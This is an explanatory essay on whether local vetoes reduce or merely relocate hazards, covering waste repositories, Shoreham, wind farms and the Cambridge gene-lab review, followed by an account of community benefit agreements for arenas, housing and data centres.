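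## Whether local refusals reduce a danger or move it: waste sites, nuclear plants, wind farms and gene laboratories

Environmental review usually lets opponents delay a project. But in some older disputes, a local body could refuse one, or came close to it, and enough time has passed to trace what happened to the danger afterwards.

### Hazardous waste

In the 1970s American factories produced millions of tons of toxic waste a year, and few towns would accept a plant to treat it. Massachusetts tried to solve the problem by negotiation. The *Massachusetts Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act* of 1980 required a developer to notify the state and the proposed host town, which then formed a local assessment committee. The committee could apply for a state grant to hire technical advisers, and it bargained with the developer over how the plant would run and what the town would receive. As the state's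 highest court explained in *Town of Warren v. Hazardous Waste Facility Site Safety Council*, the developer could not build without a siting agreement, but the act provided for arbitration if the talks stalled.

Developers proposed several plants under the act and built none. Many residents would not discuss terms for a plant they did not want, so the bargaining hardly began.

Massachusetts factories kept producing waste and sent much of it to other states. A landfill at Emelle, Alabama, in a poor and mostly Black county, was one of the country's main destinations and took waste from all 48 contiguous states. Alabama tried to discourage the imports by charging an extra $72 a ton on waste from outside the state. The US Supreme Court struck down the fee in 1992 because the Constitution does not let states discriminate against each other's trade. Alabama therefore could not refuse waste merely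 because it came from Massachusetts, even though a Massachusetts town could keep out a new plant.

Massachusetts also exports ordinary rubbish. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to the creation of the Massachusetts Resources Recovery Corporation* (2009), a bill to set up a public waste company, put net exports in 2004 at 1.6 million of the 13.9 million tons the state generated. According to MMA (2024), the association of the state's cities and towns, developers had proposed no new disposal sites, and exported waste adds to air pollution and to the burden on poorer communities elsewhere. MMA blames the complexity of state regulation, so local refusals probably explain only part of the exports.

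Nationally, refusals did less damage than people expected. In 1981 a leading member of Congress, using federal figures, predicted that the country would need between 50 and 125 new hazardous waste sites by 1985. In *Fear and Loathing in the Siting of Hazardous and Radioactive Waste Facilities*, Gerrard (1994) counted one hazardous waste landfill on a new site, at Last Chance, Colorado, and a handful of new treatment plants and incinerators. The predicted crisis never came, because disposal had become more expensive and factories had a reason to produce less waste. Prices rose partly because sites were scarce and partly because Congress tightened the rules in 1984, so to that extent the refusals may have reduced the danger. But Gerrard also found that old, leaking dumps stayed open because nobody had built replacements, so people living near them were harmed by other towns' refusals to accept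 something better.

Companies also plan around the refusals they expect. Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, examined where commercial hazardous waste firms intended to add capacity between 1987 and 1992. The neighbourhoods they chose were 25% non-white on average, compared with 18% for those where they planned no net expansion. Hamilton tested three explanations: prejudice, differences in what residents would pay for cleaner surroundings, and differences in how likely they were to organise against a firm. The likelihood of organising explained the firms' choices best. Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999) note that Hamilton's earlier study of the industry used voter turnout to measure this likelihood. Turnout is a rough substitute, since many people vote regularly without ever attending a hearing.

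If Hamilton is right, a local veto can move a risk without being used, because firms apply elsewhere when they expect a neighbourhood to fight. The neighbourhoods that would fight hardest are not necessarily those where a leak would do the most harm.

### Yucca Mountain

Nevada could veto a nuclear waste site in the state, but Congress could override the veto. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare several possible sites for burying spent fuel from the country's reactors. In 1987, after politicians from more powerful states fought to get their own sites off the list, Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas, even though Nevada had no nuclear power plant. When President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto within three months.

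The project stalled anyway. Nevada sued, and in 2004 a federal court threw out a safety standard that covered only the first 10,000 years, although the waste would be most dangerous to people nearby long after that. The government replaced it with one covering a million years, a clear case of a local objector improving safety. Nevada also refused the water rights that the project needed. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada became majority leader in 2007 and worked to cut off its funding, and the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010. Federal safety staff finished their review in 2015 and found that the design met most of the requirements, but that the Energy Department still lacked the necessary land and water rights.

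About 95,000 tonnes of American spent fuel still have no permanent disposal site, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). Most of it sits in pools and steel-and-concrete casks at the power plants that produced it. The casks are safe for decades if maintained, but the fuel will stay dangerous for many thousands of years. Nevada's success therefore left the risk with communities near reactors and passed it on to later generations. Taxpayers have also paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages because the government broke its promise to collect the fuel.

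Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, supported finishing the licence review, partly for the jobs, while the state of Nevada fought it. In New Mexico, leaders in Carlsbad lobbied for a deep repository for plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme. It opened in 1999, after the state won the power to regulate part of its operation. A waste drum burst there in 2014 and closed the site for almost three years, so local consent did not guarantee careful management.

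### Repositories that towns accepted

Finland sought the municipality's consent before it chose a site for its spent nuclear fuel. A 1987 law gave each municipality a veto that neither the government nor parliament could override. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's nuclear utilities, studied four sites in detail and in 1999 applied to build at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and parliament ratified the decision the next year. On 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began, the government gave Posiva an operating licence for the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). Posiva must still finish its tests and get them approved before it can bury any fuel (EconoTimes, *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel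 Site*, 2026).

The Eurajoki councillors decided only whether their municipality would host a spent nuclear fuel repository if experts found it safe. Finland's radiation safety authority judged whether the copper canisters would last 100,000 years. The authority and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

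Finnish law also limited where the danger could move. Until 1996, one of the country's two nuclear plants sent its spent fuel to Russia. A 1994 law ended these exports, and Finland also bans imports of nuclear waste for disposal. If Eurajoki had refused the repository, another Finnish municipality could have taken it, but the fuel could not have gone to another country.

Sweden tried imposing test drilling on municipalities in the early 1980s and met years of protest. In 1992 its nuclear waste company, SKB, began asking for volunteers instead. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, allowed preliminary studies but voted against going further in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. SKB then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. Östhammar and Oskarshamn both allowed deep drilling, and in 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, because the rock was drier and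 had fewer cracks. Östhammar did not hold its final vote until 2020, after nearly two decades of evidence.

The sequence made it less risky for a council to agree to the first study, because it could let geologists drill, learn from the results, and still withdraw. The Swedish government could have overridden a final refusal in exceptional circumstances, which made the veto weaker than Finland's, but SKB investigated only places that had agreed.

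Sweden also paid for advice that the developer did not control. A fund financed by the nuclear industry paid for the municipalities' own experts and public meetings, and gave some money to environmental groups. Critics argued that groundwater might corrode the copper canisters faster than SKB expected, a problem that reviewers who depended on SKB's own files might never have raised. In 2018 an environmental court told the government not to approve the project until SKB had dealt with the question. SKB supplied more evidence, the government approved the project in 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

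Canada copied much of this approach. Its nuclear waste organisation invited volunteers in 2010, paid for independent reviews, and let communities withdraw until they signed a final agreement. Twenty-two communities came forward. In November 2024 the organisation chose an area in northwestern Ontario, after the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue. Eagle Lake First Nation went to court, saying the site was on its territory and nobody had asked for its consent. Towns along the transport route don't have a veto either.

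In South Bruce, the other finalist, only 51.2% of referendum voters had supported the repository. *Siting noxious facilities* (Hamilton and Eynan, 2023) shows how a narrow majority can leave a place worse off. Suppose a facility would save each of 60 households $1,000 in taxes and cost each of the 40 nearest households $3,000 (invented figures). The town would vote for it and lose $60,000 overall. At those amounts, the gains would exceed the losses only if more than 75% of households benefited, so the town should require more than 75% support. Hamilton and Eynan propose calculating the required majority from local conditions in a similar way.

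The communities that consented were not a random sample of their countries. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had reactors, and many of their residents worked in the industry. That could mean they understood the risk better than other people, or that their dependence on the industry made it harder to refuse. But unlike the neighbourhoods in Hamilton's study of hazardous waste, they could refuse, and the Swedish and Canadian communities had money to hire their own advisers.

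### What replaced a nuclear plant

Local officials on Long Island, New York, stopped a finished reactor without having any authority over nuclear safety, which American law reserves to the federal government. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, federal regulators would not license a plant without an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of it. The Long Island Lighting Company was then building a reactor at Shoreham, on the island's north shore. Suffolk County studied the roads and declared in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely. Most routes off the island run west, so many people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company offered to have its own employees direct traffic, but state courts ruled that it could not exercise police powers.

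The county knew more than Washington did about what it was judging, but it refused after the company had spent most of the money. The plant cost about $5.5 billion, compared with an original estimate of under $100 million. Federal regulators granted a full operating licence in 1989, after the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for a dollar to be dismantled. The reactor had run only at very low power, for tests. Customers kept paying for the plant through their electricity bills for decades.

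Long Island continued to get most of its electricity from oil and natural gas. If Shoreham had run at 80% of its 820-megawatt capacity, it would have produced about 5.7 million megawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity releases roughly 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in an efficient gas plant and over 4 million in an oil-fired one. So the refusal removed a small chance of a disaster near the plant but added to air pollution and climate change. Long Island later also got power through a cable that comes ashore at Shoreham from Connecticut, which gets much of its electricity from a nuclear plant on the other side of Long Island Sound.

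The tactic worked only once. It failed when Massachusetts refused to join the emergency planning for the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire. Federal regulators had changed their rule in 1987 to let them assume that local officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand, and Seabrook got its full licence in 1990. Supporters of the new rule could argue that one county should not be able to waste billions of dollars by refusing to plan. But an evacuation plan is probably worse if the police have never practised it, so overriding the refusal also carried a safety risk.

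### Wind farms

A wind farm's local harms, mostly noise and a changed view, are mild compared with a reactor's, while much of its benefit goes to people who breathe less smoke from power plants elsewhere. In *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023) measured how often local people fought wind projects between 2000 and 2016. They matched almost 36,000 news articles to 1,184 projects in the United States and 231 in Canada, and two student coders read each article. They counted a project as opposed only if at least three articles described protests, lawsuits, attempts to pass blocking laws or hostile letters to the editor.

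By that measure, 17% of the American projects and 18% of the Canadian ones met opposition. The American rate rose from 13% in the first half of the period to 19% in the second, and the Canadian rate from 8% to 21%. Over the whole period, 31% of projects in the northeastern United States and 37% of those in Ontario met opposition.

| American wind projects | Without opposition | With opposition |
|---|---|---|
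| Average capacity | 70 megawatts | 110 megawatts |
| White share of local residents | 81% | 89% |
| Hispanic share of local residents | 13% | 6% |
| Median household income | $49,500 | $50,300 |
| Republican share of the vote | 67% | 68% |
| Partly or wholly community-owned | 28% | 19% |

Party and income made almost no difference to opposition in the United States, although in Canada opposition was more likely in richer places. Race and ethnicity were the best predictors of American opposition. Protests were small, with a median of 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada when articles gave the size. American opponents used the courts against 68% of opposed projects, which let small groups impose long delays.

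These figures probably understate the problem, because the main American data over-represent projects close to completion. Stokes and colleagues found 25 more opposed projects in a separate report, and developers had cancelled all but one. The cancelled projects were unusually large and in communities that were 95% white on average.

Stokes and colleagues argue that when a white community blocks a wind farm, a coal or gas plant runs for longer, and the people who breathe its pollution are more often poor, Black or Hispanic. They call this "energy privilege". They did not trace the effect for any individual project. A developer might build the turbines elsewhere, or another clean power source might fill the gap. But a developer refused in Vermont may find few equally good sites, and in the meantime a power plant in another community supplies the electricity.

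The "not in my backyard" label can also obscure ordinary complaints. In *Thirty Years of North American Wind Energy Acceptance Research*, Rand and Hoen (2017) reject it as an explanation for opposition to wind turbines. They found that opposition was strongly tied to the turbines' sound and visual effects, and that developers who ignore these concerns can make the conflict worse. A turbine moved away from bedrooms disturbs fewer people and still displaces coal. So a refusal can reduce total harm when it sends a project to a better site, as happened with the solar farm that the Quechan Tribe challenged in California.

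A government can also take away the power to refuse. Ontario did this when it promoted wind power in the late 2000s, and Stokes and colleagues write that this led to a small but concentrated backlash against the governing Liberal Party.

### Gene laboratories in Cambridge

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard and MIT could splice genes from one organism into another. Biologists had warned that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just issued safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, the most secure. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. After two crowded hearings, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

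An accident in Cambridge could have harmed the neighbours first and then people far beyond the city. Cambridge is therefore the closest of these cases to a town reviewing a dangerous AI model rather than the building that houses it.

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a citizens' board. Sullivan rejected a panel that included supporters and opponents because he thought each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. The Harvard Crimson reported that he chose nine laypeople. Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who sold heating oil, chaired the board, and none of its members did laboratory research. The others included a doctor, a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University.

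The board was supposed to take two months but took about four. It met for around 100 hours, heard scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and had opposing experts debate in front of its members as if before a jury. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, with conditions beyond the federal guidelines. Researchers doing P3 work had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The National Library of Medicine notes that each institution's safety committee had to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and that workers needed specific safety training.

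Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead. It failed, and he then joined the other eight councillors in adopting the board's recommendations, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The ordinance also prohibited P4 work and extended the federal guidelines to everyone in the city. Until then the guidelines had bound only institutions that took NIH money, so a private company could have ignored them.

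The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research, praised the board for "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. A permanent citizens' committee took over supervision, and in December 1977 three former board members were advising it on how to do its work (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

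The fears turned out to be exaggerated, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. Cambridge kept its rules and became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Biogen moved there in the early 1980s, and some firms valued the fact that the city had already settled how it would regulate them.

A little of the work did move. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert took its materials to Porton Down, a British government research site, to try to copy the human insulin gene, which US federal guidelines then allowed only in a P4 laboratory. Harvard had no P4 laboratory, so the team would probably have had to travel even without the city's ban. The experiment also moved to a more secure place, whereas a developer who leaves a strict county usually looks for a more lenient one.

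Cambridge's review of gene experiments is the best evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical danger well. The board had a narrow question, a published federal standard to start from, and many experts at two universities who disagreed in public. But the risk turned out to be small, so the board made one correct approval, and we have almost no evidence of whether it would have recognised a dangerous experiment. A county also couldn't easily copy the method for AI models while the federal government classifies tests of their hacking ability.

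### Who turns up

Sullivan chose the members of the Cambridge board, whereas most planning boards hear from whoever comes to the meeting, so a small group can capture a review without breaking any rules.

*Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) compares people who spoke at planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns around Boston between 2015 and 2017 with other voters. The researchers found 2,580 of the 3,123 people who spoke about proposals for more than one home in the voter file. These speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters, and had voted in about twice as many elections. Women made up 43% of the speakers but 51% of voters. In Arlington, where the researchers also checked property records, renters made up 39% of the town but only 22% of the speakers.

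Opponents made 63% of the comments at meetings and supporters less than 15%. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these places voted to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. Even in Cambridge, where 80% of voters supported the law, only 40% of the comments supported new housing.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a voter can sincerely support affordable housing across the state and oppose an apartment block that would flood the basement next door. So the gap could mean that the speakers were unrepresentative, that people change their minds about projects close to home, or both. Einstein and colleagues also found that age and sex predicted who came but not who opposed, so recruiting more young people or more women would not have balanced the comments. The incentive to attend seems to matter more. Neighbours know what they might lose,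 whereas the people who would move into the new homes often live in another town and don't know about the meeting.

Some speakers also had resources that their neighbours lacked. One man in Foxborough commissioned his own traffic study, which would normally cost thousands of dollars. But the speakers' expertise also supports the defenders of local review, since a fact is no less true when a wealthy retired homeowner reports it. Speakers reported water in particular basements and congestion at particular junctions, and an engineer in Andover challenged the developer's traffic counts.

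Defenders of open meetings add that low turnout is no more a reason to silence those who come than it is to cancel an election. They also argue that the speakers live with the result, and that a board judges the people instead of the evidence when it discounts their complaints because they are older or own houses. Many citizens agree. de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities and found that they preferred to hear from homeowners and long-time residents. Respondents became only slightly more interested in hearing from renters after learning how unequal participation was.

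This reply makes a strong case for letting people speak, but it is weaker on how much their numbers should count. A board should take it seriously when one person shows that a street floods, but it can't infer the view of a county of 50,000 from 23 people who say they dislike a project. Lemar (2024), in *Doing Public Participation Better*, points out that planners also have to pursue goals written into laws and local plans, even when few speakers care about them.

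Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes see a different use for these meetings. In their mathematical model, a developer listens to find out how many neighbours might sue, and changes the project to avoid a lawsuit. Supporters who fill the room only make that number harder to judge. On this account, an unrepresentative meeting can work well as a warning to the developer, but it will mislead officials who treat it as an opinion poll.

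Ignoring the people who come to meetings also has dangers. In the 1970s, farmers in Minnesota fought a high-voltage power line that would cross their land to supply electricity to other people. Zweifel-Keegan's *What can history teach us about data center resistance?* describes how they began with town meetings and formal complaints, then decided that special interests had already captured the county and utility commissions. Some of them shot out thousands of glass insulators and toppled towers. The state sent in troopers, and the power companies finished the line after years of delay.

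## Community benefit agreements: who bargains, and for what

When Massachusetts asked towns to bargain with hazardous waste companies in the 1980s, many residents refused to discuss terms. But since 2001 American community groups have signed scores of community benefit agreements, supporting projects in exchange for jobs, housing or money. More recently, cities and counties have signed similar contracts with data centre developers, and some of these contracts became public only because researchers asked for them.

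### What the neighbours are selling

A residents' group gets its bargaining power from the threat to delay a project by suing or lobbying elected officials, as Marantz (2015) explains in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?* A developer with impatient lenders will pay to avoid a delay.

Suppose a lawsuit would cost a developer $12 million in delays (an invented figure). The developer would rather pay the neighbours anything up to $12 million than face the suit, and how much they get depends on how well they negotiate, not on how much the project harms them. If its noise and traffic would cost them $30 million, even a $12 million payment would leave them worse off. If the project would hardly bother them, they can still demand payment for not suing.

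When a city attaches a condition to a building permit, the US Supreme Court requires the condition to relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. These limits bind only governments, so a private coalition can ask for higher wages or a new park. Vicki Been (2010), in *Community Benefits Agreements*, warns that courts might apply the same limits if officials pushed the developer into the deal. Been also suggests that developers might prefer to bargain with neighbours, who may settle for less than elected officials would and may find it harder to check that the developer delivers.

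Bargaining with a single coalition protects the developer from the anticommons problem, in which many groups each name a price and the total makes the project too expensive to go ahead. But someone then has to decide who belongs to the coalition.

### The Staples Center agreement

In May 2000 the owners of the Staples Center, a basketball arena in downtown Los Angeles, announced plans to build a hotel, theatre, shops and apartments around it, next to some of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Twenty-nine organisations, including labour unions, and about 300 residents formed a coalition. They could threaten to sue under California's Environmental Quality Act. The developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG), was also in a hurry, because the mayor and several council members who supported the project would soon have to leave office. The two sides reached an agreement in 2001 after five months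 of talks.

The coalition promised to testify for the project and gave up certain legal claims, including some environmental ones. In return it got promises on jobs, housing and parks that it could enforce in court without waiting for the city. Marantz read the contracts and public records and interviewed 30 people to find out what happened next.

| What the agreement promised | What Marantz found |
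|---|---|
| A goal that 70% of permanent jobs pay a living wage | Met by 2013, but AEG filed no report until 2014 |
| A goal that half of job openings go to poorer local people and other target groups | Unknown, because nobody could produce the required reports |
| One affordable home for every five homes in the district | 377 homes earned full or partial credit, but 200 were dormitory units |
| $1 million for parks and recreation | Paid, but a recreation centre opened almost six years late |

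AEG filed the 2014 wage report on the day Marantz emailed its lawyer to ask for one. The result is also hard to credit to the agreement, since the city already had a living wage law and any job with a union contract counted toward the goal, whatever it paid. Saito and Truong (2015) conclude in *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement* that AEG met its hiring goals, but Marantz objects that they give no project-wide figures for any six-month period, which is how the agreement measured success.

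The housing promise had a loophole because the contract required developers to "develop or cause to be developed" the affordable homes but set no minimum payment. In 2005, after AEG had sold some of the land, the city capped the developers' contribution at $40,000 a home. Coalition members complained that this was not enough to build one, but the vague wording gave them little basis to sue. Marantz estimates that the developers contributed about $13.2 million, a tenth of the cost of 366 homes, with public programmes and banks covering most of the rest. The dormitory, for young people in job training, did not suit families, whom the agreement was supposed to favour. The coalition dropped its objection when AEG and another company each gave $200,000 to a community land trust.

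A nearby building with no such agreement set aside at least a fifth of its 264 apartments for very poor tenants, a stricter rule than the coalition had won. But none of its apartments had three or four bedrooms, while some of the homes AEG subsidised did. The agreement probably helped larger families, even if it didn't lower rents.

AEG could also ask the city to deduct its $1 million for parks from fees it would otherwise have owed, and the coalition had to support the request. One of the coalition's lawyers did not mind, telling Marantz that money paid to the city tended to disappear into an account, whereas the coalition could direct its own share to the neighbourhood.

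The agreement did little about the harm the project might cause. It left out most of the environmental measures the coalition had proposed. The coalition had used the threat of an environmental lawsuit mainly to obtain jobs and housing, which its members may well have needed more.

### Atlantic Yards

In December 2003 the developer Forest City Ratner announced an arena and a cluster of towers at Atlantic Yards, a Brooklyn site that includes a rail yard. It then invited community groups to negotiate. Eight of them signed an agreement in June 2005, while more than fifty groups opposed the project. According to Been, only two of the eight were legally incorporated before the talks. One signatory, BUILD, incorporated days before it announced its support. Shortly after the signing, Forest City gave BUILD $100,000, office space, furniture and computers.

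In the Brooklyn Eagle's *Still No Compliance Monitor At Brooklyn's Atlantic Yards* (2012), Julian Gross, a lawyer who specialises in community benefit agreements, said that a developer's payments to the groups it bargains with usually count as a conflict of interest. At Atlantic Yards, the developer could choose the groups it bargained with and pay their office expenses.

Many of the promises were loose. Forest City agreed to "work" towards a new high school, and it could pay $500,000 instead of meeting a job-training commitment. The agreement called for an independent monitor, but the developer never hired one. According to the news site City Limits, only this monitor could have penalised the developer. The agreement also didn't specify who would be responsible if the project changed hands, and Forest City sold most of it to Greenland USA in 2014.

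The arena opened in 2012. According to the blog Atlantic Yards Report (2016), a decade after the signing, local groups had received free arena tickets and a community foundation had started in 2015, but the job-training program had failed and many other programs had never begun.

Housing had won the project much of its public support, and 2,250 of the 6,430 planned homes were to rent below market. When building stalled, a separate coalition called BrooklynSpeaks threatened to sue, arguing that the delays broke fair-housing law. In 2014 it won a settlement that set a deadline of 31 May 2025 for the below-market homes and a penalty of $2,000 a month for each one missing. When the deadline came, 876 were missing, so Greenland owed about $1.75 million a month, City Limits reported.

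New York State waived $5.25 million in Atlantic Yards fines after the developer, Greenland, threatened to sue, according to The Real Deal's *State waives $5.25M in Atlantic Yards fines after developer threatens lawsuit* (2025). A new development team then agreed to pay $12 million, less than seven months of penalties, and part of that depends on the state approving a new plan.

That plan would cost $5 billion and bring more than 5,600 homes, over 1,200 of them with income limits, according to Miller's *ESD pitches $5B plan to complete Pacific Park* (2026). The developers want 2,382 more apartments than before, only 366 of them affordable, according to City Limits' *In Atlantic Yards Reboot, New Developers Seek More Subsidies* (2026). The state has also announced $700 million for platforms over the rail yard. BrooklynSpeaks' *In the new Atlantic Yards plan, the public pays more* objects that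 the housing would be less affordable for poorer tenants than housing in comparable parts of Brooklyn.

BrooklynSpeaks, which could still threaten to sue, got a specific number, a deadline and a fine. The friendly groups that signed in 2005 got none of these for the job training or the school. But the state controlled the fine, and state officials cared more about finishing the towers than collecting the money.

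### How little anyone has measured

Been wrote in 2010 that there was "scant evidence" on whether these agreements benefit even the people who sign them. Been advised local governments to keep such deals out of planning decisions unless rules made the negotiations open, the negotiators representative and the terms enforceable. Laura Wolf-Powers, a planning scholar, noted the same lack of evidence that year. Her later chapter, *Community Benefits Agreements in a Value Capture Context*, reports that some critics regard the agreements as bribes.

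Marantz's study five years later covers a single agreement, chosen because it had everything advocates recommend, including a broad coalition, experienced lawyers and a right to sue. If results were hard to trace there, they are probably harder to trace elsewhere. But it was the first major agreement of its kind, and later negotiators may have learned from it. Marantz also leaves out political effects. The campaign may have strengthened the Los Angeles labour movement, which won a law in 2015 raising the city's minimum wage to $15 in stages.

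None of these works compares a large sample of neighbourhoods that signed agreements with similar ones that didn't. Estimates of how many agreements existed by 2008 ranged from 17 to 50, so researchers had no reliable list to sample from.

### What data centre developers have promised

The best collection of data centre agreements is the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), which compares ten. Only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is called a community benefit agreement, and the others have names such as "development agreement". Local governments negotiated these deals, so the neighbours who would hear the data centres' fans seldom took part.

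| Place | Money promised | Tax concession | Main limits on power, water or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million | None from the city | Water cap, noise limit, clean-energy rule |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | An estimated $529 million over 20 years | None |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75% to 100% of equipment tax for 25 years | Low-emission backup generators |
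| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None | Renewable energy target, with stricter terms in the permit |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75% of most equipment tax for 15 to 20 years | None |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million | None, but the county freezes its zoning | Noise limit, less drinking water for cooling |

The payments look smaller when compared with the tax concessions. Cedar Rapids would receive $18 million for a community fund while rebating an estimated $529 million in property tax, about 29 times as much. The city would still collect substantial tax, and the developer might have gone elsewhere without the rebate, but a resident who hears only about the fund would misjudge the deal. Warrenton, which had 8,429 residents in 2020, would issue $85 billion in bonds so it could own the equipment on paper and exempt it from tax.

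Lancaster gave no tax breaks. The developers had a $6 billion commitment from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers*. The city's $20.25 million is about 0.3% of that commitment.

Some of the firmest terms concern water. Each of Lancaster's two campuses may use up to 20,000 gallons of city water a day, while the previous user used 100,000 to 125,000, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. In Frederick County, the developer would pay for a system that cools the servers with treated wastewater. Once the system is working, the site's maximum allocation of drinking water would fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000.

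Frederick's developer accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, where the zoning would have allowed 70, or about thirty times the sound energy. Noise from Lancaster's campuses may not exceed the existing background level at nearby homes and parks, but the agreement gives no figure in decibels. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* adds that each campus could meet the limit by itself while the two together exceeded it. According to the city's summary, noise will be tested before and after opening, but the Federation of American Scientists found that testing happens only in response to complaints from the city, which may complain once every two years. In Festus, the developer agreed only to obey the noise limit already in the city code.

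The power terms are weaker than they sound. Lancaster's developers must use electricity "derived from clean energy sources", but they can comply by buying renewable energy credits, which are certificates for power that somebody else generated. The agreement also doesn't specify how much electricity the buildings will need. In St. Louis the developer need only make reasonable efforts to get half its power from renewable sources within five years, and faces no real penalty for missing the target. St. Louis set much firmer terms in its permit conditions, which it could impose without offering anyone anything in exchange for consent. These require battery storage, low-emission backup generators, soundproof barriers and an independent noise report every year.

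### Enforcement, and what governments gave up

Lancaster has the strongest remedies. If the developers break a promise and fail to fix the problem within 30 to 60 days, the city can ask a judge to shut the site down. It can also draw missed payments from a letter of credit, which is a bank's guarantee to pay. Any new owner takes on the same duties. But Columbia Law School doubts that a small city can easily outlast a rich company in court, and World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* notes that a city that likes the project may not want to enforce the terms. New York State's treatment of the Atlantic Yards fines supports this second point.

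Pima County, Arizona, gave up the right to seek a court order forcing the developer to keep its promises. Disputes there over renewable energy end in nonbinding mediation.

Some governments also bargained away part of their power to restrict projects later. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances that the city passes after approving the project apply to the developer only if it accepts them. Under Frederick County's agreement, any new county rule that reduces the project's density or restricts its use is a breach of contract. If the county found during construction that the generators were dirtier than expected, a stricter zoning rule could expose it to a claim for damages. Residents had tried to put the county's 2,614-acre data centre zone to a vote in November 2026, but Maryland's highest court blocked the referendum.

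### Bargaining in secret

A coalition cannot threaten to delay a project it doesn't know about. In Virginia, 25 of 31 communities with data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements, according to research cited in Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order*. Officials who sign one may know a project's size, water demand and tax break for months while neighbours know nothing. Developers can give a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a rival who learned of the plan might bid for the same land or grid connection, but that reason weakens once the developer has secured the site.

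Agreements can stay partly secret after they are signed. In DeKalb, the developer may review and redact documents before the city answers a public records request, and will pay the city's costs if somebody sues over the documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* (2026) describes how some of the ten agreements came to light only through such requests. Even in Lancaster, where the city published the text, the residents' group Lancaster Stands Up reported that it saw a version only two days before the council voted.

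Tech Policy Press calls for banning non-disclosure agreements, giving 90 days' notice of any project, holding at least three public hearings and naming the company that will use the building. A moratorium can also give residents time to bargain, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) suggests, though only if officials share what they know.

### Cutting the harm or paying people to bear it

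Quieter chillers and a cap on water use reduce the harm from a data centre without moving it to the next county. A flat payment doesn't reduce the harm, because the developer owes the same amount whether the machines are loud or quiet. Most of the data centre agreements lean towards paying people. The Federation of American Scientists found that money was the most common subject, while environmental terms were rarer and often vague or optional. Three of the ten agreements had no terms on power, water or noise.

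Money can reduce harm if the amount depends on what the developer does. Lancaster's developers must post a $10 million clean-energy guarantee, which shrinks by $2.5 million for each building that meets the rule. If they fall short, they pay from what remains. A similar guarantee for noise would give them a reason to keep replacing worn fans.

Defenders of cash can fairly reply that people accept unpleasant or risky work for higher pay, and that a town that understands a local nuisance can reasonably make the same kind of choice. Byron, New York, which has fewer than 3,000 residents, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years for hosting a large solar farm. That is more than $400 a year per resident, for a change to the landscape that they could picture before they agreed. Forbidding the payment would have either left them with the same panels and no money or prevented a deal they preferred.

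The case for these agreements is strongest when the money reaches the people who bear the burden. Festus offers to buy homes within 1,000 feet of the site, so the closest neighbours can leave. Lancaster's economic fund serves the whole city, so a family beside the generators may get nothing from it, and the small committee that decides how to spend it has no direct community representative. Data centre agreements also run for decades, and the nearest neighbours may not know what they have accepted until the data centre is running.

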